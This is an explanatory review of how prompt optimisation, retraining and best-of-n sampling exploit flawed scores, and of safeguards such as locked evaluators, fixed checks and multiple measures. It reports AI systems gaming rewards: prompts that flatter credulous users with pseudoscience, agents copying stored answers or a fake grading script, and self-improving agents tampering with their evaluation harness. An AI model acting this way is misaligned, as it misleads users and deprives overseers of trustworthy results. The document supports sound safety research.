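An error in a score can also affect systems that never change their prompts. Retraining can build the exploit into a model's weights. Sampling several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one can favour the exploit without changing the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these two methods with prompt optimisation, using a calculation with five possible answers and two flawed scores.

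| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A is too high for two rare answers, d and e, while score B is too high for the most common one. Without optimisation, the average true quality is 0.31. If a program samples eight answers and keeps the one with the highest score A, quality rises to 0.68, because the program usually keeps the good answer, c. With 100 samples, d and e turn up often enough that the program usually keeps one of them, and quality falls to 0.29. The average score A rises from 0.30 without optimisation to 0.78 with eight samples and 0.95 with 100, so someone who saw only the score would conclude that more samples were better.

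The next table compares the three routes. The formula representing retraining can shift probability freely among the answers, while the one representing prompting can shift it only along a fixed direction and by a limited amount.

| Method | True quality under score A | True quality under score B |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Retraining | Peaks at 0.67, ends at 0.40 | Ends at 0.09 |
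| Best of up to 4,096 samples | Peaks at 0.68, ends at 0.10 | Ends at 0.00 |
| Prompting | Ends at 0.60 | Ends at 0.04 |

Under score A, the restricted method does best in the end because it can't concentrate entirely on answer e. Under score B, the restriction gives little protection because the overrated answer is already the most common. The damage depends on whether a method can reach the answers that the score overrates. The final figures also depend on how far Wahi pushed each method, and Wahi used no language model, so the figures do not show that prompting is safer than retraining in practice.

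A standard inequality limits the additional error. Suppose the score's error varies by at most *M* between answers, and let *d* be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the optimised system's distribution of answers differs from the original one. If *G* is the average overrating after optimisation and *G*₀ the average before, then

$$|G - G_0| \le M\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}}$$

For the best of *n* samples, *d* is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With eight samples and score A, the inequality allows the overrating to grow by 0.78, but it grows by 0.10. The limit is even less useful for prompts, because prompt optimisers typically restrict the number of words or edits, and a single added line can change a model's behaviour more than a page of advice.

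Prompt optimisation also has longer-lasting effects than picking the best of several answers, which affects one reply at a time. An exploit in a shared prompt affects every later task until someone notices it and restores an earlier version. Wahi takes most of the evidence on prompts from the field report by the same author, so the two papers do not independently support each other.

### GEPA on deliberately flawed rewards

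If an optimiser has to write its strategy into a prompt, a reader should be able to find the exploit there. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll tested this idea with GEPA and with reinforcement learning. They used three tasks with rewards that they had designed to be exploitable:

- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contained a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint.
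- Simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas. The reward favoured agreeing with them, but only if their past conversations showed that they followed AI advice uncritically.
- The model built chains of words such as rock, roll and dice, then criticised its own work. The grader read the criticism, so admitting a weak link could lower the reward.

In all three tasks, most of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent exploitation openly described the exploitation. Retrained models that exploited the reward at similar rates mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. One GEPA prompt for the second task had the model use each user's history to sort them into skeptics and believers, debunk the idea for skeptics, and begin its explanation to believers with "Yes, credible evidence supports...". The retrained models rarely mentioned treating the two groups differently.

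Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the lines that described the exploit from the prompts. The flawed reward usually fell, while true performance rose and exploitation became less common. The prompts kept legitimate advice, such as citing psychological explanations for a user's suspicion. A loop that accepted changes only when the reward rose would have rejected this edit.

GEPA exploited the rewards less fully than retraining the model with reinforcement learning did. In two of the three tasks, none of its prompts earned as much reward. Showing GEPA examples from a retrained model narrowed the gap, even when the examples left out that model's reasoning. Some strategies may be hard to put into words. If so, reading an optimised prompt would show only part of what the reward encourages.

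Reading the prompt also won't uncover an exploit that the model uses without instruction. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out the self-criticism even before optimisation, so GEPA's prompts didn't have to include that instruction. Biddulph and Carroll had to demand criticism more forcefully before the prompts could show what the reward encouraged.

Other prompts caused exploitation indirectly. After the language model had deleted the main description, one prompt still called the task model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". This line made the task model more likely to copy the answer from a fake grading script when a question contained one. Another prompt still recommended words such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which tended to make the task model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. The deletions reduced exploitation in these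 cases but did not end it.

Biddulph and Carroll expect GEPA's prompts to stay readable unless someone trains the optimiser model to write obscure ones. But a reader cannot always tell why a readable prompt works, as with Promptbreeder's winning prompt, "SOLUTION". The researchers in these experiments also knew which exploit to look for, whereas someone checking a long prompt for an unfamiliar task might mistake a list of technical terms for harmless advice on style.

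### When the system scores its own proposals

A loop can also score proposals by the system's own judgement, which takes far less computation than checking each one. The Terminal-Bench searches without tests relied on such judgements, and GPT-5.4's success rate fell. The simplest form of self-judgement is a model's stated confidence. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026) measured how accurate this confidence is during an evolutionary search.

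The models played Contexto, a game that ranks each guess by how similar its meaning is to that of a hidden word. In each generation, a model combined or altered earlier guesses to make new ones, and the program kept the five best. The model also stated the probability that each new guess would rank in the top 100. The search did not use this probability, so it had no direct effect on which guesses survived.

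| Model | Average stated probability | Proposals that reached the top 100 | Overstated by a factor of | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 | 0.717 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 | 0.625 |

All three models were overconfident at every level of stated confidence. Gemma's confidence scores best separated its good proposals from its bad ones, as measured by AUROC, but Gemma also had the largest calibration error. A loop that kept the proposals with the highest confidence would select Gemma's far more often than Qwen's, although the two models had nearly equal success rates.

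Qwen's ECE was 0.377 in the evolutionary search and 0.421 when it guessed without one. Differences in the difficulty of the positions explained about 40% of this gap, and the cause of the rest is unknown. The median Brier score did not improve, at 0.242 with the search and 0.238 without. Both scores are poor. A constant confidence of 10% would have scored about 0.09 in the search. The comparison also covers only five hidden words, so it is weak evidence that an evolutionary loop improves calibration.

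Across 1,214 rounds of selecting the best guesses, Pan and colleagues found no detectable difference in the accuracy of models' reported confidence between the guesses that survived and those that did not. New guesses did not inherit this accuracy from their parent guesses either. The models' written explanations also had no detectable effect on the search. When the researchers replaced a parent's explanation with unrelated text, filler or nothing, the next guesses were no worse.

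Pan and colleagues warn that any confidence that contributes to selection becomes a target for optimisation, which is a risk of trying to fix the problem by rewarding confident proposals or accurate reports directly. They suggest scoring the reports on proposals that the search never uses for selection, or hiding the grades from the model, but have not tested either approach.

Larger and newer models do better on a different task. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the model set a threshold and stated the probability that the result would pass it. Separate agents then ran the experiments. Over 415 proposals, the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for a baseline that always predicted the success rate from the other papers.

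Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 underestimated their chances of success, while Muse Spark 1.3 and the three OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol) overestimated theirs. GPT-6 Luna's forecasts scored 0.251, worse than the roughly 0.21 it would have got by always stating its success rate of 29%. The other five models scored better than they would have by always stating their success rates.

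Designing the experiments seemed to give the agents no special insight. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the experiment descriptions, forecast about as well. The agents' Brier score was better by 0.006 (95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse). The average forecast of all six models scored 0.179, slightly better than the agents' own forecasts.

The studies differ in too many ways to credit the better forecasts to newer models alone. Contexto ranks each guess by a fixed rule, whereas Kanke's agents chose their own experiments and thresholds. GPT-6 Astra set strict tests, and only 20% of its results passed, compared with 55% for Claude Fable 5.1. If a loop rewarded accurate forecasts, an agent that chose its own experiments could raise its score by proposing ones with obvious results. Kanke did not optimise the forecasts, so the study does not show how selection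 would affect them.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The clearest evidence for any safeguard comes from removing file access from the agents that copied stored answers. The score on the contract cases fell by 32 points, all of which had been false progress. In Wahi's later design, PROCTOR, one coordinating program runs the tests and applies changes. Separate models diagnose failures, write revisions and review them, but they have no tools and see only training cases.

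Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* gives similar advice to users of AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves program code. It recommends keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see and checking that nothing outside the editable section has changed. A program that finishes within microseconds is suspicious, because it may contain the answer. These are sensible precautions, but the guidance includes no measurements of how many exploits they prevent.

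Scaffold optimisers need this protection more than prompt optimisers because they edit code. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) reports recurring changes that compromise the evaluation or its records in real runs of several self-improving systems, often in the ancestry of the best agent.

Locking the evaluator does not correct its biases. The optimiser that copied the judge's vocabulary learned to do so only from which explanations passed, without changing the grading code.

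### Mechanical checks that outrank the judge model

PROCTOR applies a revision only if it passes fixed checks and a reviewing model approves it. The checks reject a revision that adds more than one example, makes more than two edits in ordinary cases, directs the task model to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. After applying a revision, PROCTOR reruns the training cases and restores the old prompt if the pass rate falls.

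In about 50 rounds, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The revision told the task model to use files or commands | 3 |
| The revision added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed a case that no honest agent could pass | 1 |

The six reversals are the best argument against giving a judge model the final decision. The reviewing model had approved all six revisions, including one that cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading only the text of a revision doesn't show how the task model will respond to it.

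The total of 13 somewhat overstates how well the checks worked. It includes the placeholder prompt, which the early loop accepted and a person later caught. The two revisions with too many examples may have been harmless, because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed only one. Wahi did not run the same loop without the checks, so their effect on the final prompts is unknown.

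Fixed checks are still easy to justify because they take almost no computation. On the largest test set, writing and reviewing the revision used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million. A loop can therefore use fixed checks to reject obviously invalid revisions before running any tests.

Wahi also recommends planting a case that no honest agent can pass, like the one about the full stop, and investigating any pass. This can reveal leaked answers even when nobody knows how they leaked, but it could miss an exploit that affects only some cases. The planted case must also stay out of the main score, because otherwise the loop would reward agents for passing it.

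### Several measures instead of one

The vocabulary exploit was visible because Wahi measured both how often the judge accepted the explanations and how precisely the agent found defects, and only the judge's acceptance rate improved. Adding the two measures together would have hidden the problem and might still have selected the exploit. Google Cloud warns that AlphaEvolve may raise one part of a weighted total and ignore the others, or break a rule if doing so adds more to the score than the penalty subtracts. Requiring a minimum on each measure avoids such trade-offs, provided each minimum reflects something the user needs.

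Additional measures help most when their errors differ. New test cases can reveal memorised answers, but not the judge's biases if the same judge grades them. A second judge can reveal a bias in the first, but several judges may all give higher scores to long answers or familiar phrases. Repeated optimisation against the group could then exploit these shared biases. Evidence on whether groups of judges prevent exploitation in prompt optimisation is still limited.

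A judge's average agreement with people is also a poor guide to how well it picks the best answer. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the highest-scored answer to each prompt achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones.

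Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers overall. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and about two thirds of the pairs had tied scores. In a separate test with pairs, showing the judge two answers side by side raised the share of the possible improvement it captured from 21.1% to 61.2%. For prompt optimisation, this suggests checking whether the judge can pick the better of two outputs on the same task. Landesberg did not study repeated optimisation, so a judge that passes this check could still have a bias that a longer search would exploit.

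### Reading the winning prompt

People can catch failures that nobody wrote a check for. An engineer who opened the placeholder prompt would have seen at once that it had no rubric, although its score had improved. A search usually returns one prompt, which takes much less time to read than thousands of answers. Biddulph and Carroll's experiments support this kind of review, but they used a language model as the editor, so they do not show how often a person would find the exploit.

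Rules that look reasonable are harder to assess. In Wahi's compliance work, some useful rules contained specific limits from professional standards. An optimiser could also infer such a limit from three test cases that happened to fail. The two rules might be identical, but only the standard gives good reason to expect the limit to hold for the next contract. A reviewer therefore needs to know each rule's source as well as its wording.
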